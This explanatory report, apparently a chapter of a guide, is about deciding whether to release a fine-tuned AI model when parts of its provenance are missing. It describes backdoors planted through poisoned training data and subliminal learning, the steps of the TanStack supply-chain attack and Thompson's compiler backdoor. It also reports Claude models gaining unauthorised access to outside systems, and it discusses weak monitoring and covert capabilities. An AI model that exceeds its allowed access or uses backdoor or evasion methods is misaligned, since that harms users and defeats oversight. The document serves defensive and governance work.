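Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to keep their documentation up to date, and Article 55 requires them to evaluate models that pose systemic risk and to reduce those risks. The European Commission's guidelines treat a developer's further training of its own model as part of that model's life cycle, so these duties continue after release. However, EU law sets no threshold of measured change in behaviour that automatically triggers a new evaluation.

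The voluntary Code of Practice is more specific. Developers of systemic-risk models who sign its safety chapter agree to update their safety report if they have reason to think a change has materially undermined its conclusions. Such changes can include further training, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The Code therefore covers some changes outside the weights, but the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material.

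The Commission's threshold for becoming the provider of a modified model is based only on training compute, so a new system prompt, filter or routing rule would never meet it.

Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The Act will require a new conformity assessment after such a modification. A customer who adapted Marlow's assistant to screen job applicants could come under these rules.

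If the cloud company changes a filter or compresses the model further, the AI Act probably won't require anyone to retest Marlow's assistant. Marlow would have to write retesting into its contract, along with advance notice of any change and permission to test the live system.

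## Deciding on release when part of the history is hidden

On the day Marlow plans to launch, its approver will hold signed records for some stages, a test report on candidate 3 and a contract with the cloud company, but not Tern's training data. Most approvers face gaps like this, so they need a way to tell which ones should stop a release.

### Listing the claims behind the decision

The approver can list each claim that would change the release decision if it were false. The list would include the claim that the cloud company loaded the right file, but probably not the driver version on the training machines.

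Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in roughly this way. It divides the argument that the risk is low into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. A critic can dispute either claim without addressing the whole report.

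For each claim, the approver asks who signed it, what that signer could observe, who gains if it is false, and what independent check exists:

| Claim | Who signed it | What they could observe | Who gains if it is false | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model is the one Tern published | Tern | Its own files | An attacker on the download site | Compare digests |
| The first run used only the listed datasets | Marlow's training platform | The files that the run loaded, but not their origin | Anyone who used data without permission | Repeat the run |
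| Candidate 3 gave 58 harmful answers out of 2,000 | Safety team | Every answer | Staff who want an early launch | Regrade a sample of the stored answers |
| The 8-bit file came from candidate 3 | Deployment team | The whole conversion | Hardly anyone, but mistakes are easy | Repeat the conversion |
| The API serves the 8-bit file | Nobody (the cloud company sent an email) | What its servers loaded | The cloud company, if another file is cheaper to run | Compare its answers with a trusted copy's |
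| Tern did not train on another company's outputs | Nobody | Tern knows its own data | Tern | Statistical tests, which are weak here |

Asking who gains helps the approver decide how to use limited time, without accusing anyone. Here, the cloud company's email deserves more of that time than the conversion record.

The approver then follows the chain of records from the 8-bit file back to Tern, checking that the digests match and that someone with authority for each stage signed its record.

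Small doubts add up over a list like this. If six claims each have a 95% chance of being true and their errors are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 74% ($0.95^6 \approx 0.74$). But claims from the same signer tend to fail together. Someone who breaks into Marlow's training platform can falsify both fine-tuning records, so the approver should count independent signers rather than signatures.

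### Delegating the checks

No approver can investigate every signer for every release. SLSA recommends studying a few platforms closely and then having software check what they sign. At Marlow, a security engineer would examine the training platform once and decide how much to trust its key.

An in-toto layout lets the approver put their expectations in a file that software can apply. The layout's owner lists the stages, the keys that may sign for each, the files that each stage may take in and put out, and how many people must carry it out. The owner then signs the layout and gives it an expiry date. As Spoczynski and colleagues explain, this lets a verifier confirm that only the expected parties did the work, and in the expected order. Marlow's layout could contain these stages:

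| Stage | Who may sign | Model it must take in | Signers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning run | Training platform | Tern's base model | 1 |
| Second fine-tuning run | Training platform | Output of the first run | 1 |
| Safety test at 16 bits | Safety team | Output of the second run | 1 |
| 8-bit conversion | Deployment team and one other employee | Output of the second run | 2 |
| Safety test at 8 bits | Safety team | Output of the conversion | 1 |

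When a stage needs two signers, both must do the work and report the same digests. That is realistic for the conversion, because repeating it normally produces the same file. The last row would stop Marlow from launching an untested 8-bit file, because the software would look for a test of that file and find none.

Whoever holds the layout's signing key can delete a stage from it, so the approver should hold that key and keep it away from the training team. The software also can't detect that a stage is missing if the owner never thought to include it in the layout.

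Tern could write a layout for its own stages, and Marlow's layout could refer to it. But Marlow's software would then need Tern's stage records, which Tern may want to keep private. In that case, Tern could offer a SLSA verification summary instead. Marlow should check more than the word "PASSED", because it learns very little from a pass if the verifier's policy only required a training record to exist.

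One summary can cover several kinds of evidence. SLSA (2026), in a post about a May 2026 attack, recommends such summaries because few organisations can recheck every attestation behind the software they use. However, the customer no longer sees the evidence, and so can't notice anything odd that the policy didn't cover.

Delegation also requires separation of duties, meaning that no one can approve their own changes. At the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, a contractor redirected cryptocurrency to themself by changing the code, and SLSA notes that a second reviewer could have caught the change. Marlow has only a few engineers, but it can still require a second person to approve changes to the reward code and the layout. The approver's bonus shouldn't depend on the launch date.

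### Malicious software with valid provenance

Valid records don't protect Marlow if a signer makes a false statement. An engineer could mix customers' private messages into a dataset called "public help articles", and the platform would sign a record with an accurate digest and a false description. This requires a dishonest or careless insider, but the attack on TanStack in May 2026 did not require one.

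TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. Its maintainers publish them through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and every file had a valid provenance attestation. SLSA's post describes how they did it:

1. The attackers made their own copy of the project and proposed a change to the original. A badly configured workflow ran their code with the project's privileges.
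2. Their code planted altered packages in a cache that the project's release workflow also used.
3. The release workflow later loaded those packages. The attackers' code then searched the build machine's memory and found the token that proved the workflow's identity.
4. With this token they published directly to npm and signed the files through Sigstore.

The attestations correctly named the repository, the workflow and the type of build machine. A customer who accepted only packages from the expected builder would have accepted all 84. According to GitLab, the packages contained malware that steals credentials, and each package received two malicious versions a few minutes apart. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral.

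The SLSA project says npm's provenance reaches only SLSA Build Level 2, although several reports credited the malicious files with Level 3. Level 2 doesn't require a platform to isolate one build from another, and the project argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument follows from the published requirements. In the same post, it also concedes, as Cesarano and Monperrus did after the LiteLLM attack, that a legitimate workflow can correctly sign a build its owners never intended.

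The attackers published the malicious files during two workflow runs, both of which failed. A test step caught a problem, but by then the files were already out. An alert for packages published during failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. Marlow could set a similar alert for any signed model whose training run ended in an error.

Similar cases followed. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that ten malicious versions of a programming tool appeared in August, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another npm package compromised in September.

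Attestations can still help investigators after an attack. In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image recognition. Nesbitt explains that the first malicious releases came through the project's own workflow and had valid attestations, while a later batch, uploaded with a leaked token, had none. Investigators could therefore tell the two groups apart.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

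In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why inspecting source code can't rule out this kind of attack. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, so an earlier compiler usually produced the one in use.

Thompson described a compiler with two secret additions. When it compiles the Unix login program, it inserts a password that only the attacker knows. When it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both additions into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the additions from the source code, so that anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong. Every new compiler built from that source with the old compiler will still have the backdoor. A provenance record would accurately show that the official compiler had processed clean source code.

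David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a reply in 2005 and expanded it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. His method requires a second compiler with a separate history:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result will have different bytes from the suspect compiler, but it should behave in the same way.
2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
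3. Compare the new program with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The method assumes that the suspect compiler was built by compiling its own source code with itself, and that compilation is repeatable. The two programs will then match if the suspect compiler has no hidden code. If it contains Thompson's additions, they will differ, unless the second compiler has been compromised in the same way. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, a widely used compiler. Someone still has to read the source code, because a backdoor written openly there would appear in both programs.

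SLSA's post suggests a simpler version for packages, in which independent "rebuilders" compile the published source on their own machines. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have reached those machines, so the rebuilt files would have differed from the malicious ones.

Marlow can use the same idea for its 8-bit conversion. The second employee should obtain the conversion program separately and run it on another machine. If they copied the deployment team's installation, a backdoor in the program would make both conversions produce the same wrong digest. Reproducing the training runs exactly would be much harder.

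### Hidden behaviour from recorded data

A rebuild also can't remove a problem in the training data. Suppose the supplier of Marlow's ranked answers has planted a few pairs that teach the model to reveal private details whenever it reads a certain phrase. The dataset's digest will be correct, and an honest second run will teach the model the same behaviour. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning a model's files can't reliably find subtle backdoors.

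Reading the training data may not help either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues induced a preference for owls in a language model and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy also came to prefer owls, although the sequences never mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models.

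For synthetic data, Marlow should record both the contents and the digest of the model that wrote them, and ask what is known about that model's behaviour.

### Outside reviewers with confidential access

A developer that won't publish its evidence can let an outside reviewer read it in confidence. The evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under two sets of terms, and the terms affected what readers could learn.

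METR published its first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

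Some of the examples METR read were missing from the public report. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can learn that METR reached this view but can't check whether the examples justify it.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that Anthropic's feedback had not changed any conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if developers can veto reviews, the public will tend to see the favourable ones, just as it tends to see the checkpoints that passed.

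Jurkovic and colleagues could test the report's reasoning but had little opportunity to test its facts. A developer's own search for the facts can miss things. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Preparing transcripts to hand over to METR in August led staff to discover a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

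METR had much wider access for two reviews that it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

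This time METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reviewer with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, required readers to take less on trust. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

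In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety, because companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement.

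This objection is strongest for broad judgements such as "the risk is low" and weaker for narrow factual questions, such as whether Tern's training corpus included a given dataset. If Tern let a reviewer see its data records, Marlow would learn most from the reviewer's specific answers and a list of anything the reviewer requested but didn't receive.

### A gate with three outcomes

Tan and colleagues propose building many of these checks into a program called a promotion gate. No model, dataset or package may enter training, fine-tuning or deployment until the gate has examined it. The gate checks the file's format and whether it can be loaded safely, verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans for malicious code. It can also use warnings from security tools the organisation already runs. It then allows the file, blocks it, or quarantines it until a person has reviewed it, and records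 the reasons for its decision.

In their worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint and tokenizer from a public hub. The files are unsigned, and their format can run code when opened. The gate quarantines them and lists what is missing and what would fix it, such as repackaging the files in a safer format. If the team has an isolated test machine, it can open the files there. If that triggers an unexpected attempt to contact the internet, the gate would block the files instead of quarantining them.

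The gate is still an untested proposal. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one check, the delay, the number of harmless files the gate stops, and how often people make exceptions to the policy.

Exceptions could easily become routine. Tern has signed its base model but published no training record. If Marlow's policy required one, the model would stay in quarantine until Marlow granted an exception, because nobody there could supply the record. Most companies that build on open models would have to make the same exception. A separate rule for outside base models, with its own tests and limits, would be better than waiving the main rule every time.

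### Marlow without its fine-tuning data record

Suppose the record of Marlow's first fine-tuning run is missing. The training team still has several versions of the instruction dataset but can't tell which one that run used. The second run's record and the test report on candidate 3 are intact.

The missing record could hide at least three problems. The data may have included private or licensed text that Marlow had no right to use. It may have included questions from the safety test, which would make the score of 58 harmful answers look better than it should. Someone may also have planted a backdoor. A new set of test questions would deal with the second problem, but it would do nothing about the first and very little about the third.

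Marlow can fix all this by retraining. If the first run took 500 GPU-hours and the second took about 120, repeating both at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour would cost roughly $1,900. The team would choose one version of the dataset, inspect it, record its digest and run both stages. This would produce a new model, so the safety team would have to test it from the beginning.

The approver should therefore quarantine candidate 3 and ask for new runs. Nobody outside Marlow has examined the first run, and repairing the gap in its history costs less than a day of meetings about it. Some staff will object that Marlow accepted Tern's model, whose data record is also missing. But Marlow can't fix that gap, and other users of Tern's public model may find and report problems. If the approver waived the requirement for candidate 3, teams would also learn that losing a record is an easy way to avoid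 questions about it.

If repeating the run cost millions, Marlow might instead offer candidate 3 to a few customers who knew about the gap. The model would have no access to their account records or any tools, and the trial would have a set end date. Even this would be hard to justify if there were signs that the missing dataset contained private messages, since limiting the number of customers wouldn't make using those messages lawful.

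### Marlow with an untested 8-bit file

Now suppose every record is present, including a signed record of the conversion, which two employees have reproduced. The safety team has tested candidate 3 at 16 bits, but nobody has tested the 8-bit file. Although the approver knows exactly where the 8-bit file came from, they don't know how it behaves.

The right response is to repeat the safety team's original test, which takes about four and a half hours. The team should set a limit in advance, such as 4% harmful answers, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the result.

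The team should also work out how large a change the test could detect. Candidate 3 gave harmful answers 2.9% of the time. If all 2,000 answers were independent, the difference between two such tests would usually stay within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.029 \times 0.971}{2000}} \approx 0.010$$

or about one percentage point. If the five answers to each request always came out the same, the test would really contain only 400 independent results, and the margin would be about 2.3 points. The true figure probably lies between these. An 8-bit result of 3.5% would therefore not show that compression had made the model worse, but 6% would be a good reason to stop.

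After this test, the team should run the same requests through the cloud company's API, with the real system prompt and filters, to test the system that customers will use. The local test comes first so that, if only the API run goes badly, the team knows to look at the serving system rather than the conversion.

Marlow may be able to avoid delaying its launch by serving the 16-bit version of candidate 3, which the safety team has already tested, and switching to the smaller 8-bit file once that passes the same tests. The model would need twice as much memory for a few days, and the API would still need its own check.

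### Re-testing, restricted release and refusal

| Response | When it helps | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-testing | Nobody has tested this exact file or configuration | Rare triggers, unlawful data, abilities beyond the test | Hours or weeks, depending on the test |
| Restricted release | Some doubt remains, and the developer can limit and reverse the harm | Harm to the first users, and failure of the restrictions | Lost sales and continuous monitoring |
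| Refusal | The possible harm is severe or irreversible, or a supplier is hiding something it could show | Whatever customers use instead | The whole benefit of the release |

Re-testing works best when the approver has a specific question, and is much less conclusive about the limits of a very capable model. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on background information and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. The question about Marlow's assistant is narrower, so the approver can learn more from a modest test.

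When a model is released with restrictions, someone has to verify that they are in force. Anthropic's classifiers for stopping its models from helping people make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) described the gap after the company disclosed it. If Marlow's approver allows a trial on the condition that the output filter is on, the approver should send requests that the filter should block, on the first day and regularly afterwards.

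Refusing release makes most sense when a supplier has the missing record but won't show it to a reviewer even in confidence. A supplier that never kept the record may have been careless, but that is less suspicious than withholding it. The approver should still consider what customers would do after a refusal, since some might choose a competing assistant with no records at all.

### Strict gates and the cost of delay

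The argument for a strict gate is that most gaps are easiest to fix before release, when the people who did the work are still available, the checkpoints probably still exist, and no customer depends on the product yet. Pressure to launch also makes it easy to underestimate how much a missing record matters. A rule written months earlier helps the approver resist colleagues who want a last-minute exception.

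This argument is stronger when a release can't be reversed. Marlow can shut down its API in minutes if something goes wrong, but Tern can't recall a 140 GB file once people have downloaded it. Tern's approver should therefore ask for more evidence than Marlow's.

One argument against strict gates is that they raise too many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 files reach a company's gate each year and five are dangerous. The gate stops four of the five, but it also holds 10% of the other 995. The company must then examine about 104 files, of which only four are dangerous. Reviewers who find nothing wrong 25 times out of 26 may start approving files without reading them, and engineers may look for ways around the gate.

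Delays can also cause harm. If users have found a way to make the assistant reveal other customers' addresses, a release check that holds the fix for a week leaves those customers exposed. Even perfect records wouldn't show that the repaired model was safe, and completing them may leave less time for testing.

Marlow can avoid much of this delay by checking records as each stage finishes instead of leaving them all to launch day. For emergencies, it can keep the last approved version ready so that it can switch back without new approval. If that version has the same fault, the approver could allow a repair after a short test, provided a named person signs the exception and the full checks finish within, say, three days. Tan and colleagues likewise plan to study adjusting the gate's rules to each artefact's importance.
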